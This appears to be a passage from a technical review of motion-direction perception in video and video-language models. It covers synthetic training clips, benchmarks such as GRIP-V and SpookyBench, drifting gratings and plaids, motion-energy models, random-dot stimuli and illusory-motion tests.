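Luan and colleagues later tried 4,000 examples from MoDirect-Inst on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy on TOMATO's direction questions rose by 12.2 points, but the average over four motion benchmarks rose by only 2.4. With 4,000 of their own synthetic clips, the gains were 34.5 and 7.9 points.

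Luan and colleagues designed their clips so that the frames would reveal as little as possible about the answer without their order. For left and right, each rightward clip was as likely to occur as the same clip played backwards, which shows leftward motion. The unordered frames therefore have the same distribution for both answers, so a model has to use their order. As a control, they trained the same model on the same clips with shuffled frames, and its average rose by only 0.8 points.

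After training, the model also responded more to order. When TOMATO clips whose answer has a natural opposite were reversed, it chose that opposite 54.5% of the time, up from 19.9% before training. Removing order-free cues explains only part of the model's advantage. When Luan and colleagues let such cues back into some of their clips, the average gain was still 5.7 points, compared with 7.6 without them. Their clips also cover changes of speed, repeated movements and the order in which objects start, and this variety probably explains some of the difference from MoDirect-Inst.

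### What newer models answer

The strongest closed model in the May study was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current models. *Motion-as-Prompt* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer closed model GPT-5.5 on CLEVRER, a collection of rendered videos of simple coloured objects moving and colliding. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 72.5% of the questions about moving direction when it received one frame per second. Qwen3-VL-2B, a much smaller open model, scored 40.5%.

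When Sun and colleagues marked each object with a coloured mask and a number, GPT-5.5's score on direction rose to 84.5%. Many of its errors therefore probably came from losing track of which object was which, a problem that does not arise in a clip with a single shape. Drawing the objects' paths on the frames raised the score only to 75.5%. However, the masks lowered the average over all five CLEVRER tasks from 74.9% to 61.8%.

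Hanif, Khan and colleagues published a much broader synthetic test, GRIP-V, in *Watch, Don't Glance* (November 2026). It has 40 kinds of simulated scene, including gear trains, spinning solids, shell games and colliding shapes, and a program computes every answer from the simulation. They tested eleven models with openly available weights on 100,000 questions. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 55.6% correctly. Always giving the most common answer letter for each type of question would score 28.1%. On a smaller set that people also answered, people scored 91.2% and Qwen3.6-27B 61.1%.

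GRIP-V tests counting, measurement and prediction as well as direction, so the 55.6% score doesn't measure perception of direction alone. In the gear scenes, where many answers depend on which way a gear turns, the best model scored 58.8%. In the scenes with spinning solids, the best score was 48.0%. Always choosing the most common answer letter would score about 27% in both.

The controls show that the stronger models do use motion. Scores in these controls are rescaled so that the constant-answer baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 100. Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 30.2 to 15.6 when it was given only the last frame. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Gemma-4-31B by about 10 points each. However, objects are visible in every frame of all the clips, unlike in SpookyBench, the benchmark introduced in *Time Blindness* (2026).

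Models also struggle with direction when the camera moves instead of an object. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), eight models had to identify one of six controlled camera movements. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 24.3%, compared with 16.7% for chance and 98% for people. As with the coloured shapes, models may represent the direction even when they score poorly. *Mind the Temporal Gap* (2026) studies the direction of a car's own movement in simulated driving videos, and Luan and colleagues cite it as evidence that probes and light training can recover this direction from video-language models.

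Most of these tests don't show how well the models would do with time to reason. Lee and colleagues limited answers to 16 tokens, as did Hanif and colleagues, who also switched off reasoning modes where they could. Published comparisons suggest that reasoning helps only a little. When Luan and colleagues let Qwen3.5-9B reason at length before answering, its average on four motion benchmarks rose by 3.3 points.

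*Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) tests whether models can follow changes through a video. More reasoning lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 44.4% to 43.9%, while people averaged 90.5%. Newer closed models have similar trouble with real footage of body movement. In *SOMA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 44.8%, GPT-5.6 Luna 43.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 47.0%.

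These results don't show how often the newest closed models would fail on a single coloured shape. GPT-5.5's 72.5% is the closest figure, but it comes from a harder task with several objects and few frames. Testing current models on the MoDirect clips, with and without reasoning, would measure this directly.

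## Drifting gratings and plaids taken from neuroscience

Vision scientists often use gratings, which are parallel light and dark stripes that fill the screen and drift at right angles to their length. A grating lacks the position cue of a single disc or coloured shape. If the stripes start at a random offset (their phase), a single frame doesn't show which of two opposite directions they are drifting in. The frame still reveals their orientation, so with 16 directions, a model that sees only one frame can be right 50% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

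### Speed and flicker

Gu, Li and colleagues used gratings to test a network in *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026). The brightness of their stripes at point (x, y) in frame t is

I(x, y, t) = ½ [C sin(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ − vt)) + B].

Here θ is the direction, v the speed in pixels per frame, f the spatial frequency in stripe cycles per pixel, C the contrast and B the average level. With C and B both set to 1, brightness runs from 0 to 1. Gu and colleagues set v to 4 and f to 0.05, so the pattern repeats every 20 pixels. Adding a random number inside the sine would randomise the phase.

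At any fixed point, the brightness goes through f × v cycles per frame, or 0.2 cycles with these settings. This flicker rate is the temporal frequency, and rearranging the product gives

speed = temporal frequency / spatial frequency.

Vision laboratories measure distance in degrees of visual angle. Stripes with 0.5 cycles per degree that flicker at 4 cycles per second (4 Hz) move at 8 degrees per second.

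A unit tuned to flicker can easily pass for one tuned to speed. If a unit responds most strongly at 4 Hz and the experimenter shows it only stripes of 0.5 cycles per degree, its response peaks at 8 degrees per second. Other stripe widths would expose the mistake, as this table of speeds in degrees per second shows:

| Cycles per degree | 2 Hz | 4 Hz | 8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
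| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The flicker unit responds best in the 4 Hz column whatever the stripe width. A unit tuned to 8 degrees per second responds best along the diagonal.

*Functional architecture for speed tuning in primary visual cortex of carnivores* used a much larger grid on ferrets, with 8 directions, 8 spatial frequencies and 7 temporal frequencies, or 448 gratings in all. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a curve in which

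log(preferred temporal frequency) = ξ × log(spatial frequency) + constant.

The slope ξ is the speed index. When ξ is 0, the neuron prefers the same flicker rate at every spatial frequency. When ξ is 1, its preferred flicker rate doubles when the spatial frequency doubles, so its preferred speed stays the same.

In flies, T3 cells follow the speed of a grating, while T4 and T5 cells follow its temporal frequency. In *Columnar neurons support saccadic bar tracking in Drosophila*, T3 cells responded similarly to two gratings that moved at 36 degrees per second, one repeating every 18 degrees at 2 Hz and the other every 36 degrees at 1 Hz. The T3 cells did not distinguish between directions, so a visual system can have a speed signal that carries no information about direction.

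A grid of gratings would also help test whether the early speed signal in V-JEPA 2 measures only the amount of change between frames. For a grating, the average squared change in brightness is proportional to 1 − cos(2πn), where n is the number of cycles per frame. This change depends on flicker and contrast but not on stripe width. At 24 frames per second, all the 4 Hz gratings in the table change by the same amount, although their speeds range from 4 to 16 degrees per second. An 8 Hz grating changes three times as much. A probe therefore could not read speed accurately across the whole grid from the amount of change alone.

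Failure on such a grid would be less informative. Many neurons in MT, the brain's motion area, respond to the frequencies of a sine grating rather than its speed. However, Rezai, Boyraz Jentsch and Tripp (2016), in *A Rich Source of Labels for Deep Network Models*, note that stimuli containing many frequencies do elicit responses to speed. A network could likewise miss the speed of pure stripes and still encode the speed of a richer texture.

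### Stripes that appear to go backwards

Video shows a drifting grating as a series of jumps, and large jumps can reverse its apparent direction. If the stripes repeat every 16 pixels, moving them 12 pixels to the right each frame produces the same video as moving them 4 pixels to the left. People usually see the shorter jump, which here is a slower drift to the left. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wagon wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

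To avoid it, the grating has to move less than half a period (0.5 cycles) per frame. At exactly half a period, the light and dark stripes swap places, and the change fits motion in either direction equally well.

The limit applies to the frames that the model receives, which may be fewer than the frames in the file. A 10 Hz grating at 24 frames per second moves 0.42 cycles per frame, which is within the limit. If the model receives only every second frame, the grating moves 0.83 cycles forward between frames, which looks like 0.17 cycles backward. A model that correctly reports the motion in its input is then marked wrong. At one frame per second, the rate at which GPT-5.5 received the CLEVRER videos, a 4 Hz grating doesn't appear to move at all.

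Aliasing is also a reason to use smooth sine stripes. Sharp-edged stripes contain finer sine waves, the strongest of which has a third of the stripes' period. If sharp stripes repeat every 16 pixels and jump 4 pixels per frame, the main wave is well within the limit. But the strongest finer wave repeats every 5.3 pixels, so it jumps three quarters of its period and appears to move backwards.

### Motion as a slant in space and time

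Stacking the same horizontal row of pixels from every frame, with the earliest at the top, produces a picture in which a stationary bar appears as a vertical stripe. A bar moving right appears as a stripe that slants down to the right, and the faster the bar moves, the further the stripe leans from the vertical. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, used this picture to treat motion detection as the detection of slant. A system that detects slant does not need to find objects and match them from one frame to the next.

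Their model starts with filters. A filter multiplies the brightness at each point in a small region of space and time by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are simply a spatial pattern multiplied by a time course, the filter responds equally to leftward and rightward motion. A filter with slanted bands of positive and negative weights favours one direction. Two of the simpler filters are enough to build it, because

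sin(a − b) = sin a cos b − cos a sin b,

where a depends only on position and b only on time. Changing the minus on the right to a plus gives a filter for the opposite direction.

One slanted filter is still an awkward detector, because its response swings between positive and negative as the stripes pass. Adelson and Bergen therefore pair it with a second filter that is a quarter of a cycle out of step. If the first response is A cos φ, the second is A sin φ, and the sum of their squares is

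(A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A².

For A = 2, the two responses might be 2 and 0 at one moment and 1.73 and 1 a little later. The sum of their squares, called the motion energy, is 4 both times and stays constant while the grating drifts. The last stage subtracts leftward energy from rightward energy. The result is positive for rightward motion, negative for leftward motion, and zero for a grating that stands still or flickers in place.

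Motion energy depends on contrast as well as speed, so it doesn't measure speed on its own. Doubling the contrast doubles A and raises the energy from 4 to 16. Adelson and Bergen suggest that the visual system compares several channels with different preferred frequencies. If another channel's energy rises from 1 to 4 at the same time, the ratio between the two stays at 4 to 1.

A video encoder could compute something similar. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE both begin by multiplying each two-frame block of pixels by learned weights, which applies a set of filters. A linear probe could not tell leftward from rightward gratings after this step alone, because when the phase is random, positive and negative responses cancel and the average response is the same for both directions. The probe can succeed only after a nonlinear operation such as squaring. An untrained encoder would probably also pass the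 test to some extent, because filters with random weights rarely respond equally strongly to both directions.

### The aperture problem

Gratings avoid the position cue, but they have an ambiguity of their own. Seen through a small window, stripes look the same whether they move straight across or also slide along their own length. Only the speed at right angles to the stripes is visible. If a grating's visible motion has direction θ and speed s, its true velocity (vx, vy) could be any pair that satisfies

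vx cos θ + vy sin θ = s.

Many combinations of direction and speed would make a drifting grating look the same through a small window, and these combinations form a line when plotted as velocities. Vision scientists call this ambiguity the aperture problem, and it affects any unit that receives input from only a small part of the image.

A second grating with a different orientation removes the ambiguity. The two gratings form a plaid. Each allows a line of possible velocities, and only the velocity where the lines cross fits both. Adelson and Movshon (1982), in *Phenomenal coherence of moving visual patterns*, showed that this rule, which later authors call the intersection of constraints, can give a very different answer from adding the two motions.

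Here is an example of the type they describe. One grating moves down and to the right, in direction (0.6, −0.8), at 2 pixels per frame. The other also moves down and to the right, in direction (0.8, −0.6), at 5 pixels per frame. The constraints are

0.6vx − 0.8vy = 2
0.8vx − 0.6vy = 5,

and the only solution is vx = 10 and vy = 5. The plaid moves up and to the right, although both of its gratings move down. Adding the two motions would give (5.2, −4.6), which points down. When observers in such cases see a single pattern, they report the upward motion.

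People don't always see a plaid as a single moving pattern. Adelson and Movshon found that its gratings were more likely to appear to slide over each other when they moved fast, when their directions were far apart, or when their stripes differed in width. A plaid has an exact mathematical direction even when people don't see it move that way, so a researcher who compares a model with people needs to choose plaids that people see as a single pattern.

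A network could also answer correctly without combining two motions, by tracking one of the bright spots where the stripes cross, because these move with the plaid. To see whether people do this, Adelson and Movshon added flickering random lines. Lines that interfered with one of the gratings greatly reduced the impression of a single pattern, while lines that should have disrupted the tracking of spots had almost no effect. This suggests that people analyse the separate orientations first, although *Motion clouds* (2012), which introduces a family of moving noise textures, describes a long-standing controversy about which of these cues people use. The same lines could be used to test a network.

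### Units that follow the parts or the whole

Plaids can show whether a unit has solved the aperture problem. For example, a unit that prefers rightward gratings can be tested with plaids whose two gratings move in directions 135 degrees apart. If the unit follows the components, it responds most when either grating moves right, which happens for two plaid directions, 67.5 degrees to either side of rightward. If it follows the pattern, its response has a single peak, when the whole plaid moves right.

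Real responses often lie between the two, and the two predictions may resemble each other. Researchers therefore use a partial correlation, which measures how well the responses match one prediction after allowing for the other:

R_p = (r_p − r_c r_cp) / √((1 − r_c²)(1 − r_cp²)).

Here r_p is the correlation of the responses with the pattern prediction, r_c is their correlation with the component prediction, and r_cp is the correlation between the two predictions. If these are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, R_p is 0.84. Swapping r_p and r_c in the formula gives 0.46 for the component prediction, so the difference between the two correlations grows from 0.2 to nearly 0.4.

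Rideaux and Welchman (2021), in *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains*, applied this test to a small network they had trained to estimate the horizontal and vertical velocity of photographs sliding behind a 32 × 32 pixel window. The network's first-layer filters started as random noise and became slanted in space and time, much like those of the motion-energy model. The second layer contained both component and pattern units, and its units tuned to speed were more likely to follow the whole pattern. The network had to solve the aperture problem to do its task, so this is evidence that training for velocity can produce pattern units, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary video would.

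When two gratings move at the same speed in directions 120 degrees apart, the plaid moves twice as fast as either, and at 135 degrees it moves 2.6 times as fast. A unit tuned to slow motion might respond weakly to the plaid just because of its speed. Zaharia and colleagues therefore tested MT neurons with two sets of plaids. In one, the whole plaid moved at the neuron's preferred velocity, and in the other, each grating had the neuron's preferred temporal frequency.

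The shape of the window can also bias the result. Oblique stripes behind a long, narrow window seem to move along its length, as on a barber's pole, because the ends of the stripes move that way. *But Still It Moves* describes tests of an earlier version of Rideaux and Welchman's network with windows ranging from square to 16 times as long as they were wide. In tests of video models, a square frame reduces this bias, and a round window with soft edges reduces it further.

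### Grating tests of trained networks

In an early application to a deep network, de Jong, Paredes-Vallés and de Croon (2020) tested FlowNetS in *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?* FlowNetS estimates the motion of every pixel between two images, and had been trained on pictures of chairs moving over photographic backgrounds. They showed it drifting waves of many widths, directions and flicker rates, and recorded the responses of the 1,024 filters in its deepest encoding layer.

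Of these filters, 592 responded to at least one wave. The type of slanted filter that Adelson and Bergen used closely fitted the responses of most of them. Many responded best to light or dark bands about 200 pixels wide, which was also the average size of the chairs. The flicker rates they responded to best clustered near the limit of 0.5 cycles per frame, and each filter responded to a wide range of rates. De Jong and colleagues attribute this imprecision to the network receiving only two frames.

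About 15% of the active filters responded more strongly to expanding or shrinking waves than to drifting gratings, and about 45% responded more strongly to rotating waves. The figure for rotation may be too high, because the outer parts of a rotating wave move very fast. Even if a unit has a clear preferred direction for gratings, it may respond more strongly to a kind of motion the experimenter did not test.

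De Jong and colleagues also trained versions of FlowNetS whose units took input from areas 383, 255 or 191 pixels wide. They showed each version a diagonally moving bar. Versions with larger input areas could detect the true motion at the centre of larger bars. This fits the aperture problem, since a unit has to receive input from the ends of a bar to detect motion along its length.

Gu and colleagues applied the method to a model of MT in May 2026. They trained a network of three-dimensional filters on videos of human actions to produce similar features for two clips from the same video. They also placed its units on a simulated sheet of cortex and penalised differences between the responses of neighbouring units. They showed the trained network gratings drifting in 16 directions and calculated a direction-selectivity index for each unit in the layer they compare with MT.

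The usual form of this index, as *Development of visual motion integration involves coordination of multiple cortical stages* defines it, is

index = 1 − (response to the opposite direction) / (response to the preferred direction).

A unit whose response is 10 to rightward stripes and 3.2 to leftward stripes has an index of 0.68. A unit that responds equally to both directions has an index of 0, and one that doesn't respond to the opposite direction has an index of 1. Some researchers instead divide the difference between the two responses by their sum, which would give the first unit an index of 0.52. Gu and colleagues don't state their formula, but the average unit in their model responded about 0.3 times as strongly to the opposite direction as to the preferred one, which fits the first formula better.

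In their model, 72% of the units had an index above 0.5, and the median was 0.68. The index for macaque MT is about 0.77, and about 80% of neurons there show a directional preference. *A simpler primate brain* puts that share at 80 to 90% for marmosets, whether the stimulus is a grating, a bar or a field of dots.

The network became direction-selective without direction labels, but its close match to macaques is less convincing, because Gu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on neighbouring units and report these figures for the setting they consider optimal. An index based on the preferred direction is also above zero for almost any unit, since the preferred direction is defined as the one that produces the strongest response. An untrained copy of the network would provide a baseline. All the gratings had the same stripe width and speed, so the results cannot separate speed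 from flicker. The tests also included no plaids, so they don't show whether the units respond to the motion of the whole pattern or of its component gratings.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published grating or plaid test of V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE or SigLIP. Joseph and colleagues measured direction tuning in V-JEPA 2, but they used a ball whose position was a cue to its direction. Kim and colleagues come closest to a test in which single frames don't help. They trained linear probes to tell whether real clips were playing forwards or backwards, where guessing gives 50%. The probes were right 80.8% of the time with the Large V-JEPA encoder, 65.3% with SigLIP and 65.1% with VideoMAE. But a reversed real clip can look unnatural, unlike a reversed grating.

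Grating clips would be easy to generate for these encoders. If a probe could separate opposite directions on phases and stripe widths it wasn't trained on, that would be strong evidence of a direction signal that doesn't depend on an object's position. A failure would be harder to interpret, because internet video rarely shows a screen full of drifting stripes.

### Still pictures that seem to move

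Some still pictures appear to move. The best known is Rotating Snakes, a set of rings made of repeating coloured segments, which most people see as slowly turning. Showing it to a model tests whether the model, like people, reports motion where there is none. A model that reports no motion is correct, so the test measures resemblance to human vision rather than accuracy.

A 2018 study reported that PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, reproduced the illusion. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) repeated the test in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*. They gave the original network 20 identical frames of the picture, had it predict the next frames, and measured the motion between the predictions. The predicted rings turned in the direction that people see. The predictions showed no rotation for a control picture with symmetrically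 arranged segments, which people see as still.

Kirubeswaran and Storrs then trained ten new copies of PredNet on the same footage, each with different random starting weights. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted either weak motion or nothing resembling rotation. None predicted rotation for a greyscale version of the illusion, which people also see rotating. Ten more networks trained only on greyscale footage also failed to predict rotation for it. On another illusion, four of the ten colour-trained copies predicted clockwise rotation and four predicted anticlockwise. The original success therefore depended heavily on the starting weights, and a result from one trained network is little evidence about its architecture or training objective.

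Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, compared ten models that estimate motion. Eye movements strengthen the illusion of motion in people, so besides showing the picture as a still, they made it appear suddenly or jump by 15 to 120 pixels. They scored each model's output by its correlation with an anticlockwise rotation, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the opposite rotation.

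Most models gave the correct direction when the picture really rotated, but most scored close to zero on the illusion. When the picture jumped, conventional models mainly reported the jump, which was the only motion present. Only Dual, a model based on human vision, partly matched what people see, and it did so just for the greyscale and blue-yellow versions. For red-green pictures it often reported the opposite rotation, although people see all three versions turn the same way.

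Dual has a motion-energy channel and a second channel that learns more complex features. Rosario and colleagues used drifting patches of stripes, in 12 directions and 64 combinations of spatial and temporal frequency, to find each motion-energy unit's preferred direction. The motion-energy channel alone produced almost no illusory rotation. The rotation appeared when Dual combined both channels, and it grew stronger as later stages pooled motion across the picture. Earlier work had shown that motion-energy detectors can produce a consistent signal for Rotating Snakes if their output levels off at high values. The result is therefore evidence against the version of motion energy used in Dual, but it doesn't rule out a motion-energy explanation of the illusion in people.

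## Moving dots with no visible object

A random-dot video shows scattered dots that a program moves by a chosen amount from frame to frame. Even if all the dots move right, any single frame could equally well come from a video of leftward motion. The frame doesn't reveal the axis of motion either, whereas a frame of drifting stripes does. If the program moves the dots inside a hidden outline differently from those outside it, people see a moving shape that vanishes when the video is paused.

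### Lifetime and coherence

The program first scatters the dots uniformly at random. For each new frame, it shifts every dot by its velocity and replaces any dot whose lifetime has ended with a new one at a random place. If dots last eight frames and their ages are staggered, seven eighths of them move at each step and one eighth are replaced. At 3 pixels per frame, a dot covers only 21 pixels before it disappears, so a model can't follow one dot across the screen or recognise a lasting arrangement of dots.

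Coherence is the share of dots that move together, while the rest jump to random places. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes training recurrent networks to report whether dots move left or right, at seven levels of coherence from 0 to 100%. Here, coherence is the probability that a dot moves with the others at a given step, so at 51.2% coherence only about 7% of dots would follow the common motion for four steps in a row.

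At low coherence, a model must combine many dots to identify the direction of motion reliably. At 12.8% coherence, a single dot shifts in the correct direction, left or right, 56% of the time, because the dots that jump at random also shift that way half the time. A majority vote over 500 dots would be correct 99.8% of the time at this coherence and 76% of the time at 3.2%.

This calculation assumes that the model can match each dot in one frame to the same dot in the next, but all the dots look alike. With 500 dots scattered over a 224 × 224 pixel frame, a dot's nearest neighbour is about 5 pixels away on average. A dot that moves 5 pixels per frame therefore often lands closer to another dot's old position than to its own. The model has to find the shift that matches many dots at once.

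Experimenters often make matching harder by interleaving three independent sets of dots. The dots in frame 1 next appear in frame 4, each either moved or replaced, and the other two sets fill frames 2 and 3. Successive frames have no dots in common, so a token that covers two successive frames contains no trace of the motion. To detect it, a network has to compare frames three apart.

### Turning a video into dots or noise

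A program can hide a real or rendered object by replacing the original image with dots and moving each dot by the motion at its location. This requires the motion at every pixel of the original video. An appearance-free video extends the method from dots to every pixel, replacing the image with random values that move as the original did. No single frame then shows the outline of a walking person, but the noise in the person's place still moves as the person did.

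The SpookyBench clips from *Time Blindness* follow a simpler recipe for words and still objects. The program takes a mask, such as the letters of a word, and two independent patterns of black and white noise. In frame t, the value at pixel (x, y) is

foreground noise at (x, y + vt) inside the mask,
background noise at (x, y − vt) outside it,

where v is the speed and both patterns wrap around at the edge of the frame. The noise inside the letters thus moves one way and the noise around them moves the other way. If each speck of noise is one pixel, every frame consists of independent random pixels, whatever the mask looks like. No analysis of a single frame could then recover the word.

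The noise in these clips lasts for the whole clip. Any two frames contain the same foreground pattern at different offsets, so a program could in principle match frames a second or more apart. If each dot lasts only eight frames, frames more than eight apart have no dots in common.

### Cues that can survive

Random dots remove shape and texture, but they remove position cues only if the program handles the edges of the screen correctly. Suppose dots move right at 3 pixels per frame, last eight frames, and reappear at a random place when they expire or leave the screen. The 3 pixels nearest the left edge then contain only newly placed dots, because no dots arrive from further left. The density there is one eighth of normal, and it reaches normal 21 pixels from the edge. The right edge has no such gap, so a single frame reveals the direction. The program can remove this cue by making dots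 that leave on one side re-enter on the other, as it can for a single disc.

A similar gap opens behind a hidden object as it uncovers the background. New dots fill the gap within one lifetime, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short.

Speed cues are more likely to remain because faster motion changes more pixels, as it does with a single disc. Overlaying two successive frames also produces pairs of dots lined up along the axis of motion, which reveal the axis but not which way the dots moved along it.

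SpookyBench has two weaknesses. Some clips use specks of 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 pixels, and moving the two noise patterns in opposite directions puts their specks out of line. A single frame can then contain a faint outline where the mask cuts through specks. In the clips of dynamic scenes, which come from real videos of moving objects, only the noise on the object moves, so subtracting one frame from the next reveals the object without any information about direction. In the clips of words and still objects, the noise changes equally often on both sides of the outline, so a model has to distinguish the two directions.

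### Optical flow models and motion energy

Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024), in *Object segmentation from common fate*, tested whether models could find a moving object when only dots revealed it. They compared 40 trained optical flow models, which estimate the motion at every pixel, with one motion-energy model. The 40 were versions of fewer designs, trained on different datasets. The motion-energy model used the slanted space-time filters described for gratings, and a second stage combined their responses to resolve the aperture problem. Its weights came from a 1998 model of neurons in MT.

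Tangemann and colleagues attached a separate small segmentation network to each frozen motion model and trained it to mark the pixels belonging to the object. They trained these networks on 901 rendered videos of an object moving in front of a moving background. They tested each pair of models on 100 new rendered videos and on random-dot versions of those videos, which had 500 dots with a lifetime of eight frames. None of the segmentation networks had trained on dots.

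The score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. For example, if both regions cover 1,000 pixels and share 750, the score is 750 / 1,250 = 0.6. The table gives the version of each design that did best on rendered video.

| Motion model | Rendered video | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer++ | 0.908 | 0.092 |
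| GMA | 0.895 | 0.054 |
| RAFT | 0.886 | 0.132 |
| GMFlow | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| FlowNet 2.0 | 0.837 | 0.351 |
| PWC-Net | 0.729 | 0.347 |
| Motion energy | 0.759 | 0.600 |

The motion-energy model was mediocre on rendered video but far better than the others on dots. The flow models' own motion estimates were also poor on dots, and many missed the object's motion completely, so the failure did not come only from the segmentation network.

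A flow model's score on dots can depend heavily on its training data, although Tangemann and colleagues see no clear effect. The strongest version of GMFlow scored between 0.069 and 0.381 on dots depending on the training dataset, while its score on rendered video stayed above 0.82.

The motion-energy model takes nine frames as input, whereas flow models normally compare two. To check whether this explained the gap, Tangemann and colleagues gave the segmentation network the flow from the middle frame to each of the eight others. Scores on rendered video generally rose, but the best score on dots was only 0.221.

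A further experiment kept the motion-energy network's architecture but changed its weights. Training the two main filter stages further, from their original weights, raised the score on rendered video from 0.759 to 0.804 but lowered the score on dots from 0.600 to 0.468. Training all the layers from random weights gave 0.593 on rendered video and 0.027 on dots. A network whose architecture can handle dots can therefore still learn a solution that depends on appearance. Poor training may account for some of the fully retrained network's drop on dots, since it also did worse on rendered video, but that explanation doesn't apply to the partly retrained network, which improved on rendered video.

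Removing the steps that rescale each filter's response relative to the others lowered the score on dots to 0.018. Replacing the squaring in the second stage with a simpler function left the score almost unchanged at 0.609. Rescaling probably matters because a few bright dots on an empty background produce very different filter responses from a textured surface, even when both move at the same velocity.

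### Grouping dots into objects

*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem differently, with a model that assumes a scene consists of rigidly moving clusters. Each cluster contains small particles of matter, and each particle produces some of the moving points in the video. Given the points and their velocities, the model searches for the particles and clusters that best explain them.

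They tested it on 27 random-dot videos, in which some dots followed a moving object or the background and others flickered at random. Each video marked two dots, and 150 people judged whether they belonged to the same object. The model's answers had a squared correlation of 0.86 with the people's, compared with 0.04 for FlowSAM, a segmentation network that uses optical flow. Removing the clusters from the model lowered its score to 0.41 or less.

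This measures how closely the model's judgments match people's, not whether they are correct. In one video of slow sliding motion, for example, 84% of people wrongly judged that the two dots belonged to the same object, and the model made the same mistake in 88% of its runs.

The result shows that motion alone is enough to reproduce these human judgements, but it is not evidence that a trained video network can extract that motion. Li and colleagues estimated the dots' velocities with a classical method that fits a motion to small random groups of points and keeps the one that fits the most other points. The model therefore did not have to estimate the dots' motion itself, the step at which the optical flow networks had failed.

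Learned optical flow worked well on a different kind of stimulus. Li and colleagues made 140 six-frame videos of objects rotating in front of backgrounds with the same texture, so the object was hardly visible in a single frame. Their model, which used motion estimates from RAFT and an estimate of depth, scored 0.72 for overlap, compared with 0.67 for FlowSAM. RAFT had been one of the weak models on Tangemann and colleagues' dots. The scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, but they suggest that these flow networks have more difficulty with sparse, short-lived dots than with the lack of a visible outline.

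### A decoder that transfers from monkeys but not from networks

A model can fail on dots or noise for reasons that have different implications:

- A decoder trained on ordinary video may not work on noise, although another decoder could read the direction from the same features.
- It may be impossible to train any decoder, even on the noise videos themselves, which would suggest that the features lack the information.
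- A model may be unable to answer a question about information that a decoder can read from it. Lee and colleagues found this with coloured shapes.

Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, tested whether a decoder transfers. They recorded from 131 sites in two macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area best known for recognising objects. The monkeys held their gaze still while watching natural clips lasting 300 milliseconds (18 frames). The researchers also ran the clips through still-image, recurrent, and video networks.

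For each, they trained a decoder to read the direction of an object's motion. The decoder used an LSTM, a small recurrent network that takes in features one time step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones. For the monkeys, its input was the late responses of 83 neurons, from about 480 to 570 milliseconds. On natural clips, decoding was more accurate from the video networks than from the other networks.

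Dunnhofer and colleagues then applied the decoders, without retraining them, to appearance-free versions of the clips. The decoder for IT still identified the direction well. The decoders for the video networks fell to chance, and those for the other types of network also failed.

It is unsurprising that the still-image networks failed, because noise frames have no visible object whose positions the LSTM could compare. The video networks could have combined frames themselves, so their result is more informative. It suggests that the decoder had learned to use signals that depended on the object's appearance.

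The video networks may still have had a direction signal for the noise clips. Training a decoder on those clips would have tested this, but Dunnhofer and colleagues did not report doing so. A decoder trained on thousands of network features may also pick up appearance cues more easily than one trained on 83 neurons. Repeating the test with 83 randomly chosen network features would show whether the number of features contributed to the difference.

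### Words that no tested model could read

SpookyBench tests whether video-language models can say what a clip shows. To answer, a model has to use differences in motion to find a shape and then name it, but it never has to state a direction. Of the 451 clips, 210 show words, 184 show still objects and 57 show dynamic scenes.

Six people watched all the clips and identified about 98% correctly. All 29 models in the main results scored 0%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't raise their scores, and neither did having a language model accept answers close in meaning. The models often described things that were not there, and Qwen models tended to answer "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the clip showed.

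A score of 0% is less extreme here than on a multiple-choice test, where guessing earns some points. A model that detected the opposing motions but could not make out the letters would also score 0%.

Three people did worse as the frame rate fell, identifying 95.6% of a sample of clips at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10, 12.8% at 5, and none at 1. A model that samples one frame per second from a video therefore faces a task that people couldn't do either. But four of the models scored 0% at every rate up to 30 frames per second, so a low frame rate in the video file does not explain their failure.

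To find where the models go wrong, the researchers computed the optical flow with a classical algorithm and drew the boundaries between differently moving regions onto the frames. With these outlines, Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly on 51.5% of the clips and GPT-4o on 59.1%. On still objects alone, GPT-4o reached 83.3%. The videos therefore contain the information needed to identify the shape, and these models can often name it once another program has drawn its outline.

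Drawn boundaries hardly helped with dynamic scenes, where both models stayed at 3.5% or below. A moving person's limbs go in different directions, which breaks the outline into fragments. People still named 94.3% of these clips, so they must be using more than a single clean outline.

Newer models have been tested only informally. In July 2026, Mixfont's *Ghost Font* introduced a tool that writes messages in moving noise and adds a static decoy message. Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra read the decoy but missed the moving message until Mixfont told them which technique to use. Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* reported that the font also worked against ChatGPT and Gemini when a journalist tried it.

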